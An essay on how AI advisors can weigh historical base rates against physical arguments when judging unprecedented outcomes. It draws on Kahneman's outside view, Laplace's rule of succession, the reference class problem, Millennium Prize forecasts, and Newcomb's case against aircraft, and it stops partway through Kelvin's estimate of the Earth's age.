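# How AI advisors should weigh historical base rates when judging unprecedented outcomes

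## Base rates, reference classes and physical arguments

People ask AI models whether unprecedented things are possible. An investor might ask if a new kind of reactor could run, or a city official might ask if a flood could be worse than any on record. A language model that answers such a question is acting as an AI advisor, since someone may spend money, change a plan or stop worrying because of its answer. Two kinds of evidence are relevant to these questions. Precedent is how often similar things have happened before, and physical argument is reasoning from natural laws, known mechanisms and engineering limits to what is possible.

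Base rates and physical arguments can point in opposite directions. Suppose a user asks whether companies could run solar-powered AI data centers in orbit. An advisor that leans on precedent will say no, because nobody has ever operated one. The nearest precedent is a small language model trained in orbit on a single H100, an AI chip, which the physicist Matthew Buckley calls "a far cry from a datacenter" in his blog post *The Dumbest Thing I’ve Seen This Week* (physicsmatt, 2025). An advisor that leans on physics will say yes, because the structures required are big but no law of nature forbids them. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates that one megawatt of computing needs about 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators, the latter equal to a square 50 meters on a side.

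A base rate is the share of past cases of some kind in which an outcome occurred, and those past cases are the reference class. If 40 of 100 comparable projects failed, the base rate of failure is 40%. An outcome is unprecedented when the reference class contains no earlier instance of it, so whether it counts as unprecedented depends on the class chosen. A data center in orbit is unprecedented among data centers, but among satellites that carry computers it is only unusually large.

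### The inside view and the outside view

The case for starting from precedent draws heavily on an embarrassing experience that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

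He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team as slightly below average compared with those. A few minutes earlier, Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the other teams' record but had not connected it with his forecast. The team debated briefly and carried on as before. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

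The team's guesses came from the inside view, which judges a case by its own details and causes (here, the chapters written and the chapters left to write). Fox's figures gave the outside view, which judges a case by how similar past cases turned out. The outside view yields what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the one you would make if you knew only the case's category. You then adjust it for the details of the case. For example, to guess the height of a woman in New York, you start from the average for women in the city, then go up a little if you learn that her son plays center for his school's basketball team.

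Kahneman calls it a fluke that the eight years fell inside Fox's range, and he does not treat it as proof of the method. He defends the outside view on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it.

The inside view tends to be too optimistic because people leave out unlikely problems one by one, even when there is a substantial chance that at least one will occur. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a building that can finish on time only if there is no late delivery, strike, freak weather and so on. Ten independent hazards at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. A planner cannot list everything that might go wrong, but the finishing dates of past projects already include the effects of whatever did.

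Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people make two opposite errors because they treat each problem as unique. They forecast too boldly because they base their forecasts on their plans, and they are too cautious about risk because they consider one gamble at a time and overlook how much the risks even out over many.

### Base-rate neglect

The outside view was a remedy for base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by its particulars and ignore how common the outcome is. Psychologists had already measured this error in the laboratory.

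Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer. The averages were 50% and 55%, so more than doubling the number of engineers raised the average by only five points. Without a sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. But even an uninformative sketch led people to ignore these base rates: the description of "Dick" (30, married, able, well liked) gave no clue to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups.

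The best-known version is about taxis. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a hit-and-run at night identifies the cab as Green, and a court test finds that this witness gets either color right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green? According to Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, 147 people answered this problem across three studies, and their most common answer was 80%. Bayes' rule gives a different one. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

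$$\frac{15}{85} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} = \frac{12}{17}$$

Odds of 12 to 17 are a probability of 41%. The cab was more likely Blue, even though a fairly reliable witness picked Green.

Bar-Hillel explains this by arguing that people rank information by how relevant it feels, and testimony about this cab feels more relevant than a fact about cabs in general. In one experiment she describes, people chose among several arguments, including the correct one, that both facts matter. Half of them chose the argument that only the witness's testimony matters. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* cites earlier experiments on the engineers and lawyers problem, in which people neglected the base rate considerably less when they watched the random draw or made it themselves.

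Current language models mostly avoid this mistake when the question includes the base rate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others structured problems like the taxi problem, and their answers followed Bayes' rule almost exactly. Small models make errors when similar problems are written as stories. GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by about 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B's by about 30, though on only four problems each. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested earlier models and also found that larger and newer ones did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of their questions about beliefs correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly.

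So an AI advisor can do the multiplication. In the orbital data center case, though, the user supplies no base rate, and the obvious choice is zero.

### Three questions inside "is it feasible?"

Separating the meanings of "Is it feasible?" resolves much of the conflict between the two answers about orbit. The question can mean at least three things, and for orbital data centers the answers differ.

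- Do known laws permit it? Yes. Sunlight is plentiful in orbit, and a warm radiator sheds heat into empty space with no air or water to carry it off. Turyshev's areas are large but finite.
- Could engineers build it with known means? Perhaps. Solar panels and radiators already fly, and so has one AI chip. Nobody has put them together at this scale, and Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, list chip failure, radiation, bandwidth and an immature supply chain among the open problems.
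- Will it happen by a given date? That depends on what "it" is. Suppose the claim is that by the end of 2027 an orbital data center will sell general computing to customers on the ground for less than its rivals on Earth. Then the answer is no, or as close to no as a forecast should come.

The reason for that last answer is cost. Turyshev assumes about 40 kilograms of hardware per kilowatt and compares it with ground infrastructure that costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, launch and construction together can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much, excluding the spacecraft. The narrower claim that early systems will process satellite data in orbit would deserve better odds, since Turyshev considers it credible.

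The answer to the question about laws depends mainly on physical argument. The middle question requires both physical argument and precedent. The question about dates depends mainly on precedent, because schedules, budgets and permits have a long record even when the machine itself has none.

Writers on the subject often confuse the three questions. The title of Tomaswick's news report *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (2026) suggests a law of nature, but the report concludes that the necessary technology is a long way off, which is an obstacle that better technology could remove. Four days later, Tomaswick covered the economics separately in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (2026). *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, is more careful than its title. It argues that cooling is hard because a vacuum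 is an excellent insulator, and it limits its verdict to present or near-future technology. It therefore answers the middle question, and a user who read it as an answer to the first would wrongly conclude that physics rules out orbital data centers.

### "Never happened" and "cannot happen"

"This has never happened" does not mean "this cannot happen". An outcome is impossible only if something prevents it, such as a conservation law or a hard engineering limit. Zero instances in a reference class are evidence of such an obstacle only to the extent that the outcome had chances to occur. A thousand serious attempts that all failed are strong evidence of an obstacle. For a megawatt data center in orbit, there have been zero successes in zero attempts, so the base rate is undefined rather than zero.

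Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this limit of their method in their 1977 report, which describes many prediction problems as essentially unique, with little or no useful record of similar cases. Their example is predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. For such problems, they wrote, the expert has only the particulars of the case to go on. They suggested a partial solution, which is to predict a different quantity. There may be no reference class for the cost of developing a wholly new product, for example, but a forecaster can still use the percentages by which other development projects have overrun their budgets.

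McKinsey Quarterly, a consultancy's magazine, goes further, claiming that a reference class exists even for ground-breaking innovations. Its example is EMI, a record company with little experience of diagnostics or of selling to hospitals, which entered the medical market in the 1970s with Godfrey Hounsfield's invention, the CT scanner. This is more consistent with what Kahneman and Tversky wrote than it first appears. Many companies had entered unfamiliar markets, and their results were a fair guide to EMI's business prospects. Hounsfield's scanner did produce images, but those companies' results could not have shown whether it would.

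An AI advisor that confuses the two statements makes a wrong dismissal, calling an outcome impossible or negligible when the evidence gives it a real chance. The opposite mistake is to infer "this will work" from "no law forbids this". It leads to wrong acceptance, which means calling an outcome feasible or likely when the evidence is against it. The two errors can be equally harmful to a user.

An advisor can give an outcome a low probability without dismissing it, and a low probability is often right, partly because evidence for a rare outcome has to be very strong before the outcome becomes likely. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022) uses the example of a 99% accurate test for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because false positives outnumber true ones by about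 a hundred to one. Similarly, a clever physical argument that an untried machine will work may be good evidence but still too weak to make success likely.

The other reason, which Kahneman and Tversky give, is that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly announcing many others. In their example, an editor's enthusiasm for a manuscript suggests sales of 12,000 copies, when books of that kind average 4,000. If the editor can tell the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky's correction keeps 60% of the gap, giving a forecast of 8,800. They concede that forecasts made this way will almost never pick out a record-breaker. But an advisor that gave every bold proposal good odds would be right about the few that succeed and mislead the backers of the rest.

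Whether a low probability is right depends on calibration, which means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. People are usually poorly calibrated. When they name a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but in the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were almost perfectly calibrated, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. Someone judging an unprecedented outcome has neither, so if an advisor gives an outcome a 3% chance and it happens, that is little evidence against the advisor. Scoring rules test calibration over many such answers.

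The difference between 3% and "impossible" matters even when the user would do the same thing today in either case. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so an advisor that starts at 1% and then meets evidence twenty times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false moves to about 17%, while one that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Statisticians have long studied how far above zero to start when the record holds no instance, and they have formulas for it.

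## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

If an event has never happened in the historical record, its probability could still lie anywhere in a wide range. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in 25 years. If the annual chance is 5%, the chance of 25 years without the event is still more than 25%. That falls to 5% only when the annual chance reaches about 11%.

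### Formulas for an empty record

The oldest formula is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all those values:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

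By the same formula, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by the chance of *n* failures in a row, 1/(*n* + 1), gives the chance that another failure follows the first *n*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). After 25 failures, it is 1/27, or 3.7%.

A forecaster doesn't have to start by treating all probabilities of success as equally plausible. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting assumption that puts more weight near 0 and 1, which suits things that either hardly ever work or nearly always do. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of success on the next try, or 1.9% after 25 failures.

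The rule of three gives an upper bound on an event's probability instead of a best guess. The bound is the largest *p* that would still produce *n* trials in a row without the event 5% of the time, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If a surgeon's first 25 patients all survive a new operation, the upper bound on its death rate is 12% (the exact figure is 11.3%), so the surgeon cannot rule out that it kills one patient in nine.

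| Failures so far | Laplace | Jeffreys | Rule of three (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 25 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

These rules would have given useful estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. From those 24 flights, Laplace's rule would have given 3.8% and Jeffreys's version 2%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%. By the rule of three, the managers would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure from the record alone.

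All three formulas use only the count, a limitation Laplace recognized. He calculated that someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years should bet 1,826,214 to 1 on its rising tomorrow, but added that the odds are incomparably better for anyone who understands why it rises. Laplace's rule also gives a perpetual motion machine a 0.1% chance of working after a thousand others have failed, which is far too high for something that physics forbids.

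The formulas are also nearly useless when there have been no attempts. For the megawatt data center in orbit, which no one has attempted, Laplace and Jeffreys both give 50%, and the rule of three gives no bound. The 50% comes entirely from the formulas' starting assumptions, so an AI advisor that reported it as a finding would be misleading.

### What counts as a trial

Counting past failures requires first choosing how long a trial lasts. If people have pursued a technology for 25 years without success, that could be 25 failed years or 300 failed months. By then the choice barely matters, since Laplace's rule gives a 3.7% chance of success in the next year if the trials are years and 3.8% if they are months. At the start of an effort it matters a great deal, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance whether it lasts a year or a month. Even with yearly trials, the rule gives a new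 project a 91% chance of succeeding within a decade, which is too high for nearly all ambitious projects.

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He wanted a starting probability for AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. In place of Laplace's built-in one-half he put a first-trial probability, *f*, taken from the record of comparable efforts. In the simplest version, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

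$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. For one-year trials, Davidson's central value for *f* was 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He based this on how often ambitious research goals succeed, how often a technology transforms society and how quickly mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a research field, the 65 years without success through 2020 give a chance of about 0.3% for the next year and 4% for the years through 2036. Laplace's rule would give about 20% for the same period.

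These priors are "semi-informative" because they use the start date, the effort spent and the fate of similar projects, but leave out evidence of how close the technology is. Measuring effort is the hard part. A problem is more likely to be solved in a year when 10,000 people work on it than in a year when ten do, so Davidson also defined trials by the growth of research effort and of the computing used to train AI systems. Both had been rising fast, and counting them raised his overall central estimate to 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

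What counts as a trial can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the total effort ever spent on a problem doubles every five years. If each unit of effort counts as a trial, the next five years will contain as many trials as the whole past, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in that period near 50%. If each calendar year counts as a trial, and 25 have passed without success, the chance is only 16%. Choosing between the two requires a view about what causes success. If more computing does nothing for a problem, counting it as extra trials inflates the estimate.

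### The reference class problem

A similar choice arises with every base rate, even when there is plenty of data. The logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, but that nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go. Venn's point was that anything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, each of which may have its own frequency.

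Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if enough of them had been counted. The advice works fairly well for insurers, who have millions of cases. It fails when the case is new, because the narrowest class is empty and can be widened in many ways. An orbital data center could count as a large structure in orbit, a first product from a space company or an infrastructure megaproject. None of these classes is narrower than the others, and their success rates differ.

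In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects more than frequency definitions of probability. The other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, also face a version of it if they offer any guidance about what to believe. He proposes treating probabilities as conditional from the outset, so that a person has no single probability of living to 80, only a probability given that they are a smoker, or a woman, or both.

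It suits an AI advisor to state the assumption behind its estimate, because a user can examine and dispute "about 18%, if the last 25 years are a fair guide" but not a bare "18%". If several sensible reference classes give very different numbers, the answer should include the spread.

### Base rates for breaks with the past

Precedent includes breaks with the past, which one can count, but people who argue from precedent usually argue that things will go on as before.

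In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years fit a series of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every 224,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every six under industry. It grew a few hundredfold in each mode before the next took over. If the pattern held again, a new mode could arrive within a century, and the economy could then double in days or weeks.

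Hanson's choice of reference class has some merit, because someone who extrapolated growth from within the farming era would have failed to predict the industrial era. But the class contains only two transitions, and the figures for early output are largely guesswork. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another growth mode. The pattern is a reason not to put the chance of a new mode at zero, but it is a poor basis for predicting when one would begin.

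*Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measured sudden jumps in individual technologies by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. It found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead on some measure, and 53 more that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons, for example, delivered several thousand years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Others were the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean, and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures.

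Jumps that look impossible from the trend line have precedents. It is harder to estimate how common they are, because AI Impacts collected cases that people thought likely to be discontinuous, and a random sample of technologies would surely contain fewer jumps. The chance of such a jump for a given technology in a given year is still small.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 forecasters had to estimate the chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved within five years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) explains that the institute offers $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve. The institute announced the problems in 2000, and by 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, in a proof that Grigori Perelman posted online in 2002 and 2003.

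One way to answer is to count problem-years, meaning one problem standing open for one year. Between 2000 and 2025, six problems were open for 25 years each and the Poincaré conjecture for about two and a half, which makes 152.5 problem-years and one solution. Six problems over the next five years make 30 problem-years. At the same rate, the expected number of solutions is 30/152.5, or 0.197, and the chance of at least one is

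$$1 - e^{-0.197} \approx 18\%$$

But the problems were old when the institute chose them. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the question of P versus NP dates from 1971. If each problem has been open for about 100 years on average, the record is one solution in 700 problem-years. The expected number of solutions in the next five years is then 30/700, and the chance falls to about 4%.

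The starting date alone changes the estimate fourfold, and either date is defensible. Counting from 2000 excludes a century of failed attempts, which the institute picked these problems for having survived. Counting from the beginning includes decades when there were far fewer mathematicians and the tools were worse. A broader class of problems gives another figure. *Resolutions of Mathematical Conjectures over Time* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 117 years. If the six open problems were typical of these, the chance would be 16%, though they are presumably harder than most.

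Both calculations assume that the rate is constant, that the problems are equally hard and that solving one tells you nothing about the others. They also estimate the rate from a single solution. A standard 95% interval for such an estimate runs from about a fortieth of it to more than five times it, which turns the 18% into a range of 0.5% to 67%. Finally, they give the rate for any solver, and the record contains almost no evidence about AI, which had barely attempted these problems before 2025.

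The chance that AI solves a problem first is the chance that anyone solves it, multiplied by the chance that the first solver is AI. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks for the second number, and in late 2025 the forecast from 230 people was 38%. Multiplying gives 7% from the shorter record and under 2% from the longer one. This estimate is crude because a solution that came soon would be more likely than average to come from AI.

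### What forecasters said

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people in industry for their forecasts. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

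| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record since 2000, any solver | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| Record of 100 years per problem, any solver | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Median expert, AI solves or assists | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, AI solves or assists | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' medians are higher than either base rate at every date, even though the base rates also count human solutions. So the median expert already expected AI to speed up solutions. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

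People with low forecasts gave much more weight to base rates. Many of them pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, according to LEAP's summary of their written reasons. People with high forecasts mostly did not discuss base rates, or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. They cited gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Some low forecasters also doubted that language models could produce the new concepts such a proof would need, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

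The low forecasters' base rate correctly described human mathematics, but applying it to AI was the weak step in their reasoning. Capable AI systems had made almost no attempts, so their record was more like the orbital data center's than like 25 years of failure.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and a coauthor of the LEAP research, gave 2%, 40% and 80%. He explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. When the interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, he rejected it because the problems had been around for about 100 years on average. That should have made him more pessimistic than the other panelists, but he gave the base rate little weight. The DeepMind statement influenced his forecast most, and he spent some effort judging whether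 the man who made it was a serious person. He also suspected he was more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it.

His 2% for 2027 has a different explanation, which is in the prize rules.

### Two solutions in 2026

The first AI solution came about a year after the survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. The agents showed that they can by finding a case in which part of the fluid speeds up without limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba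 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The attempt did produce progress on a related problem, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he said he had found "working with Claude" (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026).

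The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, volunteers had used several independent programs to check that it proves the right statement and that every step is valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on the same day as the Riemann proof.

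Four problems remained open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and Yang–Mills and the mass gap. When checked the day after the Riemann announcement, Naru News' explainer *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* mentioned new solutions in 2026 only for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

A single solution would have been only weak evidence against the base rates, since events with an 18% chance are common. Two in quick succession are harder to attribute to luck. At the rate since 2000, the chance of two or more solutions in the 14 months after the survey was about one in 980. At the 100-year rate, it was about one in 20,000. The assumption of a constant rate had failed. So had the assumption that the problems were independent, because the same advance in AI made both solutions possible.

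Counting trials by effort rather than calendar time would have given a closer estimate. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they put in about 100 years of working time. In calendar time, that work added less than four days to a record of 25 years or more. Someone who counted effort in 2025 would have expected the number of attempts to rise sharply, but would still have needed to judge whether an AI attempt was worth anything, which the experts disagreed about.

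### Solved, but not yet officially

AI could solve a Millennium Prize Problem without the forecasting question resolving to "yes". Under the wording in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that an AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Otherwise the question resolves to "no". Assistance counts only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

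Mayland took this to mean that a solution must satisfy the prize rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. On that reading, a "yes" by the end of 2027 required a solution published by the end of 2025, so he lowered his forecast to 2%. Many of the low forecasters in the survey made the same argument. For 2030, the publication deadline is the end of 2028, which both proofs could meet. However, the award can take much longer than two years, as Perelman's took more than seven.

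The question does not mention a two-year wait, so it can be read more loosely. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the news of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but predicts a long struggle to understand the proof and defends an unhurried evaluation. The survey's organizers may or may not count such statements as credible reports of a solution.

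If they decide that they are not, the question for 2027 will resolve to "no", and Mayland's 2% will score better than the experts' 10%, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. An AI advisor can easily mislead a user in either direction. It should tell a user who asks that AI has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, but that almost certainly no one will collect the $1 million for either by the end of 2027, since the institute would have to change its own rules first.

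## What a physical argument can show about feasibility

A record of failures alone cannot rule out a perpetual motion machine, so an advisor needs physics to call one impossible. But physical arguments differ greatly in strength, and people have often mistaken weak ones for strong ones. An 1848 Scientific American article, excerpted by JF Ptak Science Books (2021), called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", though only perpetual motion is impossible.

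### Four kinds of physical argument

The table puts the arguments in rough order of strength and gives the sense of "feasible" that each one bears on.

| Argument | Example | Question it bears on | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a well-tested law | Perpetual motion | Do known laws permit it? | An overlooked source of energy |
| Natural example | Birds, for flight | Do known laws permit it? | Differences between the example and the proposal |
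| Design analysis with safety margins | Drexler's nanofactories | Could engineers build it? | A part that does not work at all |
| Scaling estimate | Newcomb on aircraft | Could engineers build it? | A change of design |

A machine that runs forever while doing useful work would have to put out more energy than it takes in, which conservation of energy forbids. No engineer can build a machine by any date if the laws of nature forbid it, so this argument answers all three questions about feasibility. People can still misapply it. In 1903 radium was giving off heat with no visible fuel, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, in an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, thought it came close to perpetual motion. The energy came from the atomic nucleus, so radium did not violate conservation of energy.

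A natural example proves only that what it does is possible. Birds show that an object heavier than air can fly, but Newcomb was right that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". A man weighs more than any flying bird, and engineers had nothing like muscle to drive the wings.

Design analysis means calculating whether a particular machine would work. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology", applies it to machines that nobody has the tools to make yet, and calls this exploratory engineering. Since he cannot test the design, he leaves wide safety margins, for example by assuming that parts are weaker and fail more often than he expects. If the machine still works on paper, a real one probably would too. At best, this shows what engineers could build with better tools.

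A scaling estimate is quicker. It calculates how one quantity, such as weight, grows with size while the rest of the design stays the same. It is the weakest of the four because engineers rarely leave the rest unchanged.

### Newcomb's case against aircraft

Newcomb was among the most famous scientists in America when he argued in McClure's Magazine in 1901 that no one could build a useful aircraft by known means. He repeated the argument in an essay that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to October 22, 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

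His main argument had four steps:

1. The air supports a wing in proportion to the wing's area.
2. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight.
3. Each doubling therefore halves the support that the machine gets for each pound of its weight.
4. Beyond some size, the machine cannot lift even itself.

Newcomb suspected that this size was smaller than a man. The largest flier he mentioned was the condor, which weighs much less than a man and was said to struggle to take off after a heavy meal. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he predicted that the first successful machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a person would take "some new metal or some new force".

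The arithmetic is correct, but the argument rests on an unstated premise that the large machine must be a scaled-up copy of the small one and fly no faster. Newcomb came close to recognizing this. He conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that his law applied only to machines built on the same model, and he explained that a tilted wing can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. Lift increases with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can make up the lost support by flying about 41% faster. Heavier flying animals also make up for lost support with speed. A study described in Scientific American's nineteenth-century article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* found that they have less wing for their weight.

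Flying faster takes more power, so the real obstacle was the weight of the engine. Newcomb considered steam and electricity, but gasoline engines already existed. Alberto Santos-Dumont had used one in the airship that won him a prize in 1901, as Today in Science History recounts. The Wrights built a light gasoline engine of about 12 horsepower. A braced frame of spruce and wire stiffened their wings without any new metal.

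Newcomb also thought landing might be impossible. He pictured a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second who could not slow down without falling "a dead mass". The Wrights' machine flew at only about 45 feet per second. Otto Lilienthal had already landed gliders some 2,000 times in the 1890s before a crash killed him, which was some evidence that a pilot could slow down and land safely.

Newcomb supported his physics with precedent. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they first discover something new in nature. He compared flight to squaring the circle, but mathematicians had proved that squaring the circle was impossible, whereas attempts at flight had only failed so far. He considered his own demonstration as complete as any in physics. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted this claim after Harry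 Atwood flew between the two cities in 1911.

### Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age

Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, used the Earth's heat to argue that it could not be immensely old, as geologists of his day believed. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) reconstructs his reasoning.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth began at about 3,900°C throughout and that its surface has been cold ever since. Heat escapes through the rock, and the cooled outer layer gets thicker. As it does, the temperature rises more and more gradually with depth, so the rise measured in a mine today reveals how long the Earth has been cooling. If $T_0$ is the initial temperature, $G$ is the rise in temperature per meter of depth and $\kappa$ is the thermal diffusivity of rock (how readily heat spreads through it), the age is

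$$t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

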